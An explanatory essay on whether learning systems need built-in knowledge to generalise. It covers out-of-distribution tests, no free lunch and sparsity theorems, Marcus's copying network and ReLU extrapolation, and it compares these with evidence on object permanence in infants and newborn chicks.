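# Built-in knowledge and the limits of generalisation in learning systems

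## What does it mean for a learner to start without knowledge and to generalise?

Machine learning is the practice of building computer programs that improve at a task by working through examples of it, rather than by following rules someone wrote in advance. Most of the systems now in wide use, such as chatbots and image recognisers, are artificial neural networks, which are long sequences of simple arithmetic whose results depend on millions or billions of adjustable numbers. A learner *generalises* when it correctly handles cases that were not in its training. Neural networks tend to generalise when new cases resemble the old ones, and they often fail when the resemblance is weak. One explanation is that they start with no knowledge of the world, while human infants may be born expecting solid objects, a space for them to move through and other agents with their own aims. To judge that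 explanation, we need to say what makes a case new and what it would mean for a learner to start with no knowledge.

### How a neural network learns

One example is a neural network that names the bird in a photograph. Its makers collect 100,000 photographs of 100 species and label each with its species. The network receives a photograph as a grid of numbers that record the colour and brightness at each point. Its first layer multiplies these by adjustable numbers (the *weights*), adds up the products, replaces any negative sum with zero, and passes the results to the next layer, which does the same with its own weights. The last layer outputs 100 numbers, one for each species, and a final step turns them into probabilities.

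At the start the weights are random. In *Invariance of object detection in untrained deep neural networks*, the researchers drew each weight of their untrained image recogniser from a bell curve centred on zero, with a spread that depended on the size of the preceding layer. A bird network with random weights gives every species a probability of roughly 1 per cent, whatever the photograph shows.

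Training needs a measure of error, the *loss*. A common choice is L = −ln p, where p is the probability that the network gave to the correct species. With p = 0.01 the loss on a photograph of a robin is about 4.6; with p = 0.9 it would be about 0.1. For each weight w the program works out the slope ∂L/∂w, the rate at which the loss would rise if that weight alone went up a little. It then moves every weight a short way in the direction that lowers the loss:

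w ← w − η · ∂L/∂w

Here η is a small number that sets the length of the step. Training repeats this correction many thousands of times, each time with another batch of photographs.

This procedure is gradient descent. In *The New Associationism*, the philosopher Rothschild (2026) argues that it also trains systems very different from a bird recogniser. A language model guesses a missing word, and the right answer is already in the text. An image generator guesses the noise added to a picture. The procedure contains nothing specific to birds or words, so on Rothschild's account networks begin with virtually no information about their tasks.

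### Five tests for a bird recogniser

Suppose the 100,000 photographs came from hobbyists in northern Europe who upload their best daytime shots. The *training distribution* is the population of cases from which the training examples came, here all the labelled photographs that those hobbyists might just as well have uploaded. Classical learning theory, as *From Approximation to Emergence* (Zhao, 2026) describes it, starts with such a distribution and works out how large a sample must be for a rule chosen on the sample to do nearly as well as possible on the whole population. *Visual Representation Learning Does Not Generalize Strongly Within the Same Domain* (Schott, von Kügelgen and colleagues, 2021) points out that this mathematics does not directly cover a test in which the population has changed. A case is *out-of-distribution* if the training distribution would rarely or never produce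 it.

| Test | Example | Out-of-distribution? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| New photographs of known species | Another hobbyist's robin on another garden fence | No |
| Known species in a new setting | A robin on the deck of a ship | Yes |
| New combination of familiar properties | A white crow, when every crow in training was black and every white bird was something else | Yes |
| A bird larger than any in training | A golden eagle with a wingspan of 225 cm, when no bird in training exceeded 200 cm | Yes |
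| A species never seen | A kiwi, which is not among the 100 species | Yes |

Ecologists photograph wild animals with automatic cameras and want a network to identify them, often in new settings. *WILDS* (2020), a collection of tests built from practical problems, includes such photographs of 182 species. The training photographs come from more than 200 cameras and the test photographs from different ones, so the light, camera angle and vegetation change while the species stay the same. Conklin (2025), in *Information Structure in Mappings*, gives the more everyday example of horses. Most horses in image models' training pictures were on grass, so the models have trouble with horses standing anywhere else.

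A change of this kind is called *covariate shift*. If x is the input and y the right answer, *State-of-the-art generalisation research in NLP* (2022) defines it as a change in p(x) while p(y | x) stays the same. Here, that means the right name for any given photograph stays the same even though the mix of photographs changes. Field data seldom fit this definition exactly. The proportions of each species also differ between the *WILDS* cameras, so the best guess for a blurred grey shape can differ from one camera to the next.

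Recognising the white crow and the large eagle requires other kinds of generalisation. Schott and colleagues tested these separately, using artificial images in which they controlled every property. In their composition test, a network might train on small hearts and large squares and then be tested on large hearts and small squares. In their extrapolation test, it might train on small and medium objects and then be tested on large ones. A network passes the composition test only if it treats shape and size as separate properties, although nothing in training forced it to. Likewise, a bird recogniser could correctly identify every crow in its training set using a rule that relies on blackness. Handling new combinations of familiar concepts is *recombination*, known in the technical literature as compositional generalisation. In language, it means handling familiar words in contexts where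 the model has never seen them.

*Extrapolation* is prediction for values beyond the range seen in training. Suppose the bird program also estimates wingspan, and its training photographs only show birds with wingspans up to 200 cm. Many different functions from picture to wingspan give the same estimates up to 200 cm but different ones above it, and the training photographs provide no basis for choosing between them.

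It is less clear what would count as passing for the kiwi. The network has 100 outputs, none of them "kiwi", so it must divide its probability among wrong names. The most we can ask is that no name gets a high probability, or that the program flags the picture for a person to look at. *Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) calls the arrival of classes absent from training *semantic shift*. A survey, *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (2025), treats covariate and semantic shift as the two prevalent kinds. That division is too coarse for the present question, because the white crow, the 225 cm eagle and the robin on the ship all have names on the list and so all count as covariate shift. A network could easily recognise the robin on the ship and fail on the crow.

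The answers in the table also depend on knowing what the training photographs contain. Hardly anyone has that knowledge for a language model trained on a large part of the internet. *At the Edge of Understanding* (2026) describes how hard it is to say what would be truly out-of-distribution for such a model, and so uses a small one instead. The small model was trained only on a collection of machine-written children's stories, which were expected to contain no typing errors, and then tested on stories with typing errors added. Few tests of large commercial models offer that much control, so when one of those models copes with a "new" case, its training data may have included something similar.

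### Why "no built-in knowledge" is a matter of degree

A *concept*, for present purposes, is a category, property or relation that a system uses to sort or predict cases: "bird", "heavier", "same". Labelled photographs do not settle which concept a network will end up with, because many rules fit them equally well. Conklin traces this point to the philosopher Nelson Goodman: data always leave open which generalisation produced them. Something other than the data therefore has to do the choosing. *Inductive bias* is whatever makes a learner prefer one rule over another when both fit the data equally well. (Whether a learner could do without any is a question with a mathematical answer, and the proofs come next.)

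For example, a program that can only draw straight lines needs very few points, and it generalises correctly if the true relationship is a straight line, but not otherwise. Neural networks can represent almost any curve, but they could still favour some curves over others. In *Neural Redshift*, Teney, Hartmann and colleagues (2024) tested for such a preference without training anything. They filled networks with random weights, fed in a regular grid of points, and drew the outputs as a grey-scale image. They then scored how complicated the pattern was, using measures such as how much rapid variation it contained and how far a standard compression program could shrink it.

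With random weights, networks of the common ReLU type, which replace negative sums with zero, almost always produced smooth, simple patterns, however many layers they had. Networks with other kinds of unit produced much more intricate patterns when they had more layers or larger weights. Teney and colleagues also built a network with no preference between slow and rapid variation. Its output looked like static, and although gradient descent could train it, they judged it practically useless. So a network favours some answers even before training, and this preference explains part of its success.

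*Built-in knowledge* here means inductive bias about how the world works that is present before learning, whether evolution or a designer put it there. A leaning towards smooth patterns is a borderline case. It has nothing to do with birds in particular, but it helps because real data tend to be smooth. Convolutional networks, a long-standing design for images, are a clearer case. They apply the same small set of weights to every patch of the picture, so whatever the network learns about a robin's breast in the top left corner also applies in the bottom right, without further learning. *Parallel development of object recognition in newborn chicks and deep neural networks* describes this as hardcoded spatial knowledge. It has effects even before training. In *Unraveling the complexity of rat object vision requires a full convolutional network*, researchers showed an untrained convolutional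 network shifted, resized or rotated objects, and its pattern of successes came closer to that of real rats from layer to layer.

The makers of the bird recogniser also chose to sort birds into 100 categories by species, and to treat mistaking a robin for a wren as exactly as serious as mistaking it for an eagle. Their photographs come from people who point the camera at the bird. A network can acquire all this without anyone having written down a fact about birds.

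The label "blank slate" therefore fits no working system. The psychologist Gary Marcus, a prominent critic of deep learning, has written cognition as a function f(a, r, k, e) of algorithms, representational formats, innate knowledge and experience. He has taken his opponents to set r and k to zero and a to almost zero. The philosopher Buckner (2023), in *From Deep Learning to Rational Machines*, objects that hardly any of them ever held this view. A mind with no structure would learn nothing from experience. The remaining disagreement is about how much structure a learner needs and how specific it has to be.

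### Evolution, designers and pretraining

A learner's knowledge before it starts a task can come from several sources, and confusing these sources leads to mistakes in arguments about innateness.

Evolution is one source of built-in knowledge. In *A critique of pure learning*, the neuroscientist Zador (2019) argues that clever learning contributes little to most animal behaviour, and that animals learn very fast because they are born with highly structured wiring. The genome is too small to list every connection in that wiring. *NeuroAI for AI Safety* (2024) puts the mismatch at a factor of a million or more. Evolution must therefore supply compact rules for growing a brain. Designers also supply short rules with wide effects, such as the repeated weights of a convolutional network, an idea they took from the mammalian brain.

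*Pretraining* is a first stage of training on a large general dataset, before any training for a particular task. Schott and colleagues took networks already trained on a huge collection of everyday photographs, replaced the last layer with a random one, and trained the whole network on their own images. They list pretraining among the inductive biases, and it does work like one for the later task, since the network starts with detectors for edges and textures. But it is different in kind, because the network learned those detectors from data. If a pretrained network then copes with white crows, its success is evidence of what learning can do, not of innate knowledge. Pretraining also makes the five tests harder to interpret, since a species missing from the bird photographs may well be in the general collection.

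### The claim in its strong and weak forms

Nativists and empiricists have argued over the origins of knowledge for centuries, and most of them now hold positions between the extremes. By the definitions Buckner takes from the philosophers Stephen Laurence and Eric Margolis, empiricists hold that nearly all concepts come from the repeated use of a few innate general-purpose systems, while nativists hold that innate concepts or special-purpose learning systems also play a key part. Nativists differ widely over how much is innate. Jerry Fodor at one time counted nearly every simple concept as innate, including CARBURETOR, while psychologists of the *core knowledge* school propose only a handful of early abilities to represent such things as objects, number, space and agents. The classic dispute is over language. English-speaking children come to reject "Who did he trust Jack after seeing?"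 although no parent explains the rule. *A Unified Assessment of the Poverty of the Stimulus Argument* (2026) sets out the rival explanations, which are that children are born with a constraint specific to language, or that the speech they hear is rich enough for general learning to find the rule. Empiricists can now cite neural networks as evidence. According to *Naturalistic Computational Cognitive Science* (2025), these networks learn complex features of syntax that were once thought to require innate structure, and they do so from roughly as much language as a person gets.

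The nativist argument about machines has a strong form and a weak form. The strong form is that broad generalisation is impossible without innate knowledge. Buckner reports that some critics think deep learning will never capture even the basics of human thought because it lacks the mind's innate "startup software". The weak form is that a learner without such knowledge needs far more data and fails more often. Conklin makes two observations that could support the weak form. People learn their native language from a small fraction of the text used to train a large language model, and models have struggled with unfamiliar sentences even after training on more language than a person would hear in 200 lifetimes.

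What the strong form claims depends on what "innate" covers. If any inductive bias counts as innate, few empiricists would disagree, and *Generative Linguistics, Large Language Models, and the Social Nature of Scientific Success* (2025) treats it as a matter of logic that every learner is both innately primed and data-driven. The claim becomes worth testing when "innate" means knowledge about particular parts of the world, such as the persistence of objects. A single system that started without such knowledge and still generalised broadly would then refute it.

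That result would not refute the weak form, because the weak form is about quantities: how many photographs, how many words, how many errors on white crows. Testing it against people also requires experiments on infants to find out what they begin with. Rothschild thinks the success of deep learning has undermined one old argument for nativism, that innate knowledge must exist because nobody could give a workable account of learning. He thinks it does not affect the evidence from child development for specific inborn biases about number, agents and space. Even a nativist who is right about children could be wrong about engineering, where the dispute is over whether a machine that needs too much data needs built-in knowledge or just more data.

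## Can a learner generalise without any built-in assumptions?

Goodman's point that data always fit more than one rule has a mathematical counterpart. In the 1990s the computer scientist David Wolpert proved that all learning methods do equally well on unseen cases when we average over every rule the world might follow. Results of this kind are called *no free lunch* theorems, and a small counting example shows why they hold.

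### Four possible answers for two unseen birds

Suppose a program has to predict whether a kind of bird eats fish from whether it has webbed feet, whether it has a hooked bill, and whether it is mostly white. Three yes/no facts give 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 kinds of bird. The program has seen six of them, and of those, the kinds with webbed feet ate fish and the others did not. The two kinds it has not seen are both white with a hooked bill, and only one has webbed feet. There are four possible labellings of these two kinds, and all four fit the six known cases perfectly, including the natural guess that the webbed-footed kind eats fish and the other does not.

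| Does the webbed-footed kind eat fish? | Does the other kind? | Score of the guess "yes, no" |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Yes | Yes | 1 of 2 |
| Yes | No | 2 of 2 |
| No | Yes | 0 of 2 |
| No | No | 1 of 2 |

The average score is 50 per cent. Any other guess gets the same four scores in a different order, so it also averages 50 per cent. Adding more inputs does not raise the average. *A measure for the complexity of Boolean functions* proves that a trainable network's error on unseen cases, averaged over all yes/no functions, is 0.5 whatever the learning algorithm. The proof pairs up functions that agree on every case except one. A learner trained on the shared cases makes the same prediction about the remaining case for both functions, so it is right for one and wrong for the other.

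Statisticians often choose between two learning methods by holding back part of the data and keeping the method that predicts it better. Averaged over all possible rules, keeping the method that predicts it worse would work just as well.

The main objection is that the real world is not a random draw from all possible worlds. Giving every rule equal weight amounts to deciding each kind of bird's diet by a separate coin toss, so knowing the diets of six kinds doesn't help a learner predict the seventh's. The theorem therefore assumes a world in which the past is no guide to the future, whereas in the real world a bird's feet are related to what it eats.

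In the same example, a program can generalise if it correctly assumes that the label depends on at most one of the three facts. Of the 2⁸ = 256 ways to label the eight kinds of bird, only eight fit this assumption: "always", "never", and two rules for each fact. Any two of these rules disagree on at least four kinds of bird. Only two kinds are unseen, so the six known cases always rule out all but one of the eight. If the true rule is among them, a program that considers only these eight will label both unseen kinds correctly.

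The objection is a good one, but the program still needed a restriction that the six known cases did not supply, since they fit all four rows of the table. It succeeded because that restriction matched the world. Marcus (1998), in *Rethinking Eliminative Connectionism*, makes the same point with numbers. If 2 goes with 2, 4 with 4, 6 with 6 and 8 with 8, most people expect 7 to go with 7. A rule that copies even numbers and subtracts one from odd numbers fits those pairs just as well but gives 6. Marcus concludes that no learner is entirely free of bias. That bias need not contain any information about birds; it can be a general preference for rules that use one fact.

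### Why the standard guarantees assume one distribution

Learning theory avoids the no free lunch result by limiting the rules a learner may consider and by assuming that training and test cases come from the same distribution. The second assumption makes success on training cases evidence of success on test cases. If a rule for naming birds is wrong on 1 per cent of the photographs in the distribution, the chance that 1,000 random photographs include none of its mistakes is 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 1 in 23,000. Learners choose among many rules, so they need more photographs. If a million candidate rules are each wrong at least 1 per cent of the time, the chance that any of them fits 2,000 random photographs perfectly is below 1 in 500. A rule that fits all 2,000 is therefore very probably right on more than 99 per cent of the population.

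This reasoning works for any population because, as *Beyond Statistical Learning* (György, Lattimore and colleagues, 2025) explains, a case too rare to turn up in training is also too rare to matter much afterwards. But the calculation uses the 1 per cent twice, as the chance that a training photograph shows the rule to be wrong and as the error rate in later use. These are the same number only if the training photographs and the later ones come from the same population. For example, a rule that made no mistakes on photographs taken in a garden could still be wrong about every robin photographed on a ship.

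If the population changes only mildly between training and use, the learner just needs more examples. Aaronson, Lee and Li (2026) show in *Sparsity and Out-of-Distribution Generalization* that if every sort of case is at least a tenth as common in training as in use, roughly ten times as many examples restore the guarantee. This argument gives no guarantee, however many examples there are, if some cases never occur in training.

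Their example is a network that learns to tell cats from dogs using photographs in which the top-left pixel always happens to be red, and then receives a photograph in which that pixel is yellow. Two rules fit the training data: "say what the animal looks like", and "say what the animal looks like if the pixel is red, and the opposite if it is not". A network can represent either rule about equally easily, but the second gets every photograph without a red pixel wrong. (Because the pixel is red in every training photograph, it predicts nothing in training, so it is not a *shortcut*, meaning a feature that predicts the right answer in training without being the intended concept.) Nobody expects a real network to learn the second rule, but the classical theorems cannot explain why it would not.

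### A preference for rules that use few features

Aaronson and colleagues propose an explanation based on *sparsity*. A rule is k-sparse if it depends on at most k of the n features in the input. In the fish example, the rules that used at most one fact were 1-sparse. Suppose the true rule is k-sparse and the learner only considers k-sparse rules. Then, leaving out some logarithmic factors, the number of training examples it needs is about

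m ≈ (d + k log n) / ε

Here ε is the error rate we will accept, and d measures how flexible a rule can be once its k features are fixed. The term k log n accounts for the examples needed to find the right features. It grows slowly with n, so a learner can handle a great many irrelevant features.

With that many examples, any k-sparse rule that fits them all will very probably have an error rate of at most ε on new populations too, provided that each matches the training population on the combined set of features used by the true rule and the learned rule. All other features can change completely. For example, the guarantee covers any change in the top-left pixel's colour if the learned rule uses only the animal, but not if it also uses the pixel. A preference for sparse rules helps because the rule that includes the pixel needs one more feature.

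The paper includes a small test on American census data. Aaronson and colleagues trained a simple statistical model to predict whether Californians earned more than $50,000 a year, and then tried it on Texans. The model had 711 columns of data to draw on, and a penalty controlled how many it used. Its accuracy (averaged over high and low earners) changed as follows:

| Columns used | Accuracy on held-out Californians | Accuracy on Texans |
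| --- | --- | --- |
| 8 | 82.5% | 81.7% |
| About 100 | 87.5% | 86.8% |
| About 700 | 87.6% | 77.3% |

The California results alone showed no problem with the largest model, but in Texas it did almost ten percentage points worse than the model that used about 100 columns. The models with more columns also tended to use columns whose values differed more between the two states, as one would expect from the theory. But the researchers compared the states one column at a time and did not know which columns the true rule uses, so they claim only an association between sparsity and success.

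I do not think the theorem explains why neural networks generalise, because it does not establish whether gradient descent finds sparse rules. Whether a rule is sparse also depends on what counts as a feature. No single pixel tells a cat from a dog, so a rule for recognising cats is not sparse in pixels. Aaronson and colleagues therefore extend their result to rules that depend on a few weighted combinations of the inputs, but the number of examples needed can then grow in proportion to the number of inputs.

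Goodman's puzzle raises the same difficulty. He defined "grue" as green until some future date and blue afterwards, so every emerald seen so far has been grue as well as green. "Green" is the sparser rule if the inputs are the kind of stone and the date. Goodman replied that to people who grew up with "grue" and its counterpart "bleen", "green" would be the complicated word. Aaronson and colleagues answer that experience always comes divided into features, such as sight and sound. That may be true, but evolution or a designer chose those divisions, and nothing the sensors fail to record can become a feature.

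### What it would take to be right every time

So far the aim has been a low error rate. György and colleagues at Google DeepMind argue that this is the wrong aim for deductive reasoning, where one false step spoils the conclusion. They want *exact learning*, finding a rule that is right on every possible input.

Their clearest example compares two rules for a pair of binary numbers. One rule tests whether the first number is at least as large as the second, and the other tests whether it is strictly larger, so they give different answers only when the numbers are equal. If both numbers have 20 digits and are chosen at random, a tie comes up about once in a million examples. A learner that has seen no tie cannot know which rule produced its data. By their theorem, any learner that sees fewer than about 524,000 random examples will fail on at least one of the two rules with probability at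 least 1/4. In general, the number of random examples needed grows like 2^(d/2), where d is the total number of digits in both numbers.

A learner could get around this by always guessing "at least as large", which would work if that were the rule. The theorem is therefore little guide to how a particular learner will do on a particular task. A second theorem fills this gap for learners with certain symmetries. An ordinary neural network trained by gradient descent from random weights treats all its input positions alike, and with suitable starting weights it also treats the answers "yes" and "no" alike. Swapping the two numbers and reversing the answers turns "at least as large" into "strictly larger", so such a network has no built-in bias towards either rule. If the training distribution has the same symmetry, as random digits do, this lack of bias means the network will fail to learn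 the correct rule at least a quarter of the time unless it is trained on about half a million examples or more.

These conditions matter, because György and colleagues also prove that 2d + 2 examples, or 82 in our case, are enough for any rule of this type if a teacher chooses them. The learner in that proof is a *maximum-margin classifier*, which puts the boundary between "yes" and "no" as far as possible from the nearest examples on either side. The teacher has to know both the rule and how the learner works, and the researchers expect an ordinary multilayer network to do very poorly on the same 82 examples. Still, well-chosen data can replace a huge amount of random data without building extra knowledge about numbers into the learner.

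Exactness is also a very high standard. A learner that mixed up the two rules would get about one in a million random questions wrong, and many people make mistakes more often than that. The result is therefore a weaker argument about broad generalisation than it first looks, but it does show that a learner can perform excellently on random test cases and still have learned the wrong rule.

### Why Marcus's network copied even numbers and failed on odd ones

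The theorems show that a learner needs some bias, but not how a particular network goes wrong without the right one. Marcus worked this out for a very simple task, in which a network had to copy a ten-digit binary number. The network had ten inputs, one for each digit, ten outputs and a layer of ten units between them. When he trained it on all 1,024 possible numbers, it learned to copy them.

Marcus then trained a network on even numbers only. In binary, even numbers end in 0 and odd numbers end in 1. Given a string of ones, the network copied all the digits except the last, which it turned into a 0. Changing the learning rate, the number of units, the number of layers or the order of the examples made no difference. When he informally gave adults a similar puzzle, they consistently copied the whole string.

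The explanation lies in how training changes a weight. For the weight on a connection from one unit to another, the rule is

change in weight = learning rate × error signal × activity of the sending unit

Suppose the learning rate is 0.1 and the error signal is 0.5. If the sending unit is an input with the value 1, the weight changes by 0.1 × 0.5 × 1 = 0.05. If the input is 0, the change is 0.1 × 0.5 × 0 = 0. The last digit of an even number in binary is always 0, so if a network trains only on even numbers, every weight leading out of that input keeps its random starting value. The first odd number then sends a signal through these untrained weights.

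A second problem occurs at the output end. The correct last digit was 0 in every training example, so the last output unit learned to stay near 0 whatever the input. Each output unit's incoming weights change according to that unit's own error, so the other nine units can learn to copy their digits without the last one learning anything about copying.

Marcus accepted that the network had made a reasonable inference from its data, in which the last digit was never 1, but he objected that people do not make that inference. He also argued that more experience would not necessarily help. In one test, he trained the network to copy both odd and even numbers, and then to reverse the digits of even numbers. It still failed to reverse odd numbers, so its experience with the last digit in copying had not carried over to reversing.

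This failure may be partly due to how the network receives its inputs, rather than to learning from data. Marcus (2003), in *Relations between Variables*, points out that a network with a single input for the whole number can copy any number by learning a weight of 1. But such a simple network can learn little else. It could learn to double a number, for example, but not to look up a telephone number from a person's position in the directory. *Extrapolation in NLP* (2018) describes a successful version of this approach, which converts the binary digits into one value and then fits a straight line.

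Mitchell and Bowers (2021), in *Generalisation in Neural Networks Does not Require Feature Overlap*, kept the digits separate and changed the network instead. They trained networks to copy the 16 even five-digit binary numbers and tested them on the 16 odd ones. An ordinary single-layer network got 12 per cent of the odd numbers right on average over 100 runs. A second network, which used the same set of weights at every digit position, as a convolutional network does, got 100 per cent right. Because the weights were the same, whatever it learned about copying a 1 in the fourth position also applied in the fifth.

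The second network did better than the first because it can compute fewer functions. Mitchell and Bowers compare the ordinary network's task to a puzzle in which each position has its own arbitrary symbols and the output shuffles them, so that "!h*7@" might become "8j?:y". People would struggle to extend that puzzle to a new symbol too. We find copying easy because we see at once that a 1 is the same symbol in every position. An ordinary network doesn't have that assumption built in, so it faces much the same difficulty with copying as a person does with the scrambled puzzle.

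In his undated essay *This one important fact about current AI explains almost everything*, Marcus writes that his 1998 account has basically held true ever since, and he uses it to explain why current AI systems do badly on unusual cases. I think this goes further than the proof does, because the proof covers networks that train each connection independently, while modern language models reuse the same weights at every position in a text. These models may well fail on unusual cases, but not necessarily for the reason he found in 1998.

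### Straight lines beyond the data

A related problem affects extrapolation. ReLU networks, which replace negative sums with zero, can fit a curve very closely inside the range of their training data and still go badly wrong outside it. With one input x and one hidden layer, the network computes

f(x) = b + a₁ · max(0, w₁x + c₁) + a₂ · max(0, w₂x + c₂) + …

Each term is zero on one side of some point and a sloping straight line on the other, so the graph of the sum is made of straight pieces joined at corners. Because the number of units is finite, the graph has a last corner and is a straight line beyond it. Networks with more layers can have many more corners, but still finitely many.

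Now train such a network on y = x² for values of x between −1 and 1. With enough units, its short straight pieces will follow the curve closely. At x = 1 the curve has a height of 1 and a slope of 2. Suppose the network carries on along that tangent:

f(x) = 1 + 2(x − 1)

It predicts 5 at x = 3, where the right answer is 9, and 19 at x = 10, where the right answer is 100.

The slope outside the data will not always be exactly 2, because the graph may have more corners further out. Some of these may come from units that switch on only when x is greater than 1. Such a unit outputs zero for every training example, so its weights never change during training, for much the same reason that Marcus's network learned nothing from the last digit. The corner it adds outside the data therefore depends on its random starting weights.

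People seem to do better at this. Marcus cites a 1997 study by DeLosh and colleagues in which people learned linear, exponential and quadratic relationships and could continue them past the range they had practised on, but a neural network could not.

Giving the network x² as an extra input would let it fit this curve exactly and continue it correctly to any distance. But a designer who adds x² is assuming that the curve keeps the same form beyond x = 1. If the true relationship flattened out there, the network would do worse than it did without the extra input.

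### Hidden causes that unlabelled data cannot separate

Locatello and colleagues (2019) proved in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* that a learner without inductive bias cannot, in general, find the right concepts from unlabelled data alone, even a large amount of it. Such concepts would help the learner generalise in later tasks. For example, if it had discovered from pictures of shapes that size and colour vary separately, it could handle a new combination of the two.

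The simplest case shows why. Suppose each picture depends on two hidden numbers, s for size and c for colour, which vary independently and follow the same bell curve centred on zero. If we plot many pairs of s and c on a graph, they form a round cloud. Now define two new numbers:

u = (s + c) / √2 and v = (s − c) / √2

This rotates the cloud by 45 degrees and reflects it, which leaves a round cloud looking the same. The new numbers are also independent and follow the same bell curve. Each is a mixture of size and colour, but together they describe every picture as completely as s and c do. The pictures do not change, so a learner that sees only pictures has no evidence that size and colour, rather than the two mixtures, are the real causes.

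Locatello and colleagues proved that the problem extends beyond bell curves. Any two or more independent causes that vary continuously can be mixed in infinitely many ways without changing the distribution of the data. They also trained more than 12,000 models with the leading methods of the time and found no reliable way to identify, without labels, the models that had separated the causes.

The result applies to data with no other information attached. A learner that also had labels for size could tell s from u. A learner could also do this if it knew that two pictures showed the same object at different sizes, because only one cause would have changed between them. An infant who watches a toy come closer gets similar information, but still has to treat the two views as views of one toy.

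### Does the bias have to be knowledge about the world?

A learner cannot generalise without any built-in assumptions, because without preferences it has no reason to choose one answer over another for an unseen case. The theorems require only a bias that suits the task, so they don't establish a need for innate knowledge of objects, space or other minds. Quite abstract biases can be enough. Mitchell and Bowers's network needed only to treat all digit positions alike, and in the fish example it was enough to consider rules that used at most one fact.

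Convolutional image networks are harder to classify because their shared weights amount to some built-in knowledge of space. That knowledge is still far less specific than an expectation that solid objects do not pass through each other. A nativist who relies on the theorems would have to explain why a learner needs the more specific expectation.

In 1998 Marcus argued that minds have operations over variables, such as "copy x, whatever x is", and that the networks of the day had no way to learn them. This is a claim about the format of thought, so a mind could have such operations and still know nothing about the world at birth. It is also unclear how much his critics disagree with him. Marcus holds that a network which really copies every number has implemented an algebraic rule, so he could count the network with shared weights as a success for his side. Mitchell and Bowers describe the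 same kind of success as a matter of symmetry, but the choice of description does not change what the network can do.

The theorems also do not require a bias to come from any particular source, so pretraining could supply it. Marcus's small network failed to apply what it had learned about copying to reversing, but that is weak evidence about networks with billions of weights and far more varied training. The strong nativist claim that broad generalisation is impossible without innate knowledge of particular parts of the world therefore does not follow from any of these theorems. It has to rest on evidence from animals, children and trained models.

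## What do newborn animals and infants begin with, and do trained models acquire it?

The developmental psychologist Elizabeth Spelke, the best-known advocate of *core knowledge*, holds that infants start with separate systems for objects, agents, number and space. The system for objects leads infants to expect that a solid thing will hold together, move along a continuous path and not pass through other solid things. The system for agents leads them to see people and animals as having goals. The system for number gives them a rough sense of quantity, so six-month-olds can tell 8 dots from 16 but not from 12. The system for space represents the shape of the surroundings. When Linda Hermer and Spelke disoriented toddlers in a rectangular room, the toddlers used the room's proportions to search for a hidden toy but ignored a coloured wall that would have shown them which of two matching corners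 was right.

### Infants and the vanishing box

Most of the argument has been about *object permanence*, the expectation that a thing still exists when it is out of sight. The psychologist Jean Piaget concluded that infants lack it until they are eight or nine months old, because younger infants do not search for a toy they have just seen someone hide. *Object permanence in newborn chicks is robust against opposing evidence* (Wood, Ullman and colleagues, 2024) describes this failure to search as highly replicable. But searching also takes planning and control of the arms, so an infant might know where the toy is and still not reach for it.

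Later researchers therefore measured how long infants look at events. Infants lose interest in an event they have seen many times and look longer when something about it seems new. In 1985 Renée Baillargeon, Spelke and Stanley Wasserman showed five-month-olds a screen that swung back and forth through 180 degrees, like a drawbridge. Once the infants lost interest, the researchers put a box behind the screen, where the rising screen would hide it. In one test the screen stopped when it reached the box. In the other it swung through the full 180 degrees, as if the box were not there.

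The infants already knew the full swing, so an infant who had forgotten the box should have found it less interesting than the other movement. Instead, the infants looked at it longer. The researchers concluded that the infants remembered the box and expected it to stop the screen, and a control experiment with the box beside the screen supported this.

One reply is that infants look longer at the full swing because it contains more movement, which they like to watch. Susan Rivera and colleagues reported in 1999 that infants looked longer at the full swing even when there was no box. This result is hard to reconcile with the original control experiment, and psychologists still disagree about what looking times measure. Bruce Hood, Susan Carey and Sandeep Prasada found that two-year-olds who watched a ball drop behind a screen often searched for it below a shelf that would have stopped it.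 If infants know that solid things block each other, it is odd that toddlers can't use this knowledge.

Another reply is that five-month-olds do have object permanence but learned it. A five-month-old who is awake ten hours a day has had about 1,500 hours to watch objects go behind other objects and come out again. No experiment on ordinary infants can rule this out, because nobody can control everything an infant sees from birth.

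### Chicks raised in a world where objects teleport

Researchers can control everything a chick sees. Lee, Pak and Wood (2021), in *Modeling Object Recognition in Newborn Chicks using Deep Neural Networks*, explain that chicks can walk on their first day and need no parents, so they can live in a controlled chamber from hatching. They also imprint, meaning they become attached to an object they see early in life and try to rejoin it. Researchers can therefore tell where a chick expects the object to be by where it stands.

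Justin Wood's group hatched eight chicks in darkness and put each one in a chamber whose walls displayed a virtual room. For four days before testing, the room contained only one moving object, which never went behind anything. In the easier version of the test, two screens rose from the floor, the object moved behind one of them, and a camera recorded where the chick spent the next two minutes. In the harder version, a screen slid to the middle of the room, covered the object and carried it back to one side. Each chick completed more than 700 trials. During the first minute that the object was hidden, all eight chicks spent more time near the correct screen in the easier version, and seven of the eight did so in the harder one.

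In a second experiment, Wood and colleagues showed eight more chicks an object going behind one of two screens thousands of times. For four of them, the object always came out from behind the screen it had gone behind, while for the other four it always came out from behind the opposite screen, which no continuous movement could explain. Both patterns were equally predictable, so a learner with no expectations should have picked up either. In the tests, where the object stayed hidden, all eight chicks preferred the screen it had gone behind, and the four that had been trained with the object switching screens behaved almost exactly like the others.

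The group had only four chicks, although all four showed the effect. A simpler rule, "go to the place where the object disappeared", would also produce the chicks' choices in the second experiment. That rule does not explain the harder version of the first experiment, in which the object disappeared in the middle and ended up at the side, but a chick might have passed that test by following the screen that covered the object. Even if the chicks used such rules, they had not learned them from seeing objects hidden, and thousands of counterexamples did not change their behaviour.

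Experience still affects object permanence. Earlier work from the same group found that it was impaired in chicks raised with an object that moved in visible jumps. So the chicks needed to see smooth movement, but they did not need to see an object being hidden.

Wood and colleagues suggest that learning before hatching is part of the explanation. Before birth or hatching, waves of spontaneous activity cross the retina, the light-sensitive layer at the back of the eye. Each wave is a connected patch that travels along a continuous path, rather like an object. If the brain learns from these waves during a critical period and then stops changing, the animal would hatch with an expectation about objects that is hard to alter.

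Pandey, Wood and Wood (2026), in *Transformers self-organize like newborn visual systems when trained in prenatal worlds*, tested part of this idea on *vision transformers*, networks that cut an image into small squares and learn from data how the squares relate to each other. Unlike convolutional networks, vision transformers start with no built-in knowledge of space. The researchers trained theirs on up to 160,000 frames of simulated retinal waves, with settings based on recordings from chicks. Before training, the networks grouped new objects by colour. After training, they had three features that newborn visual systems also have: early layers responded to the angle of edges, later layers grouped objects by shape, and units in later layers drew on larger areas of the image.

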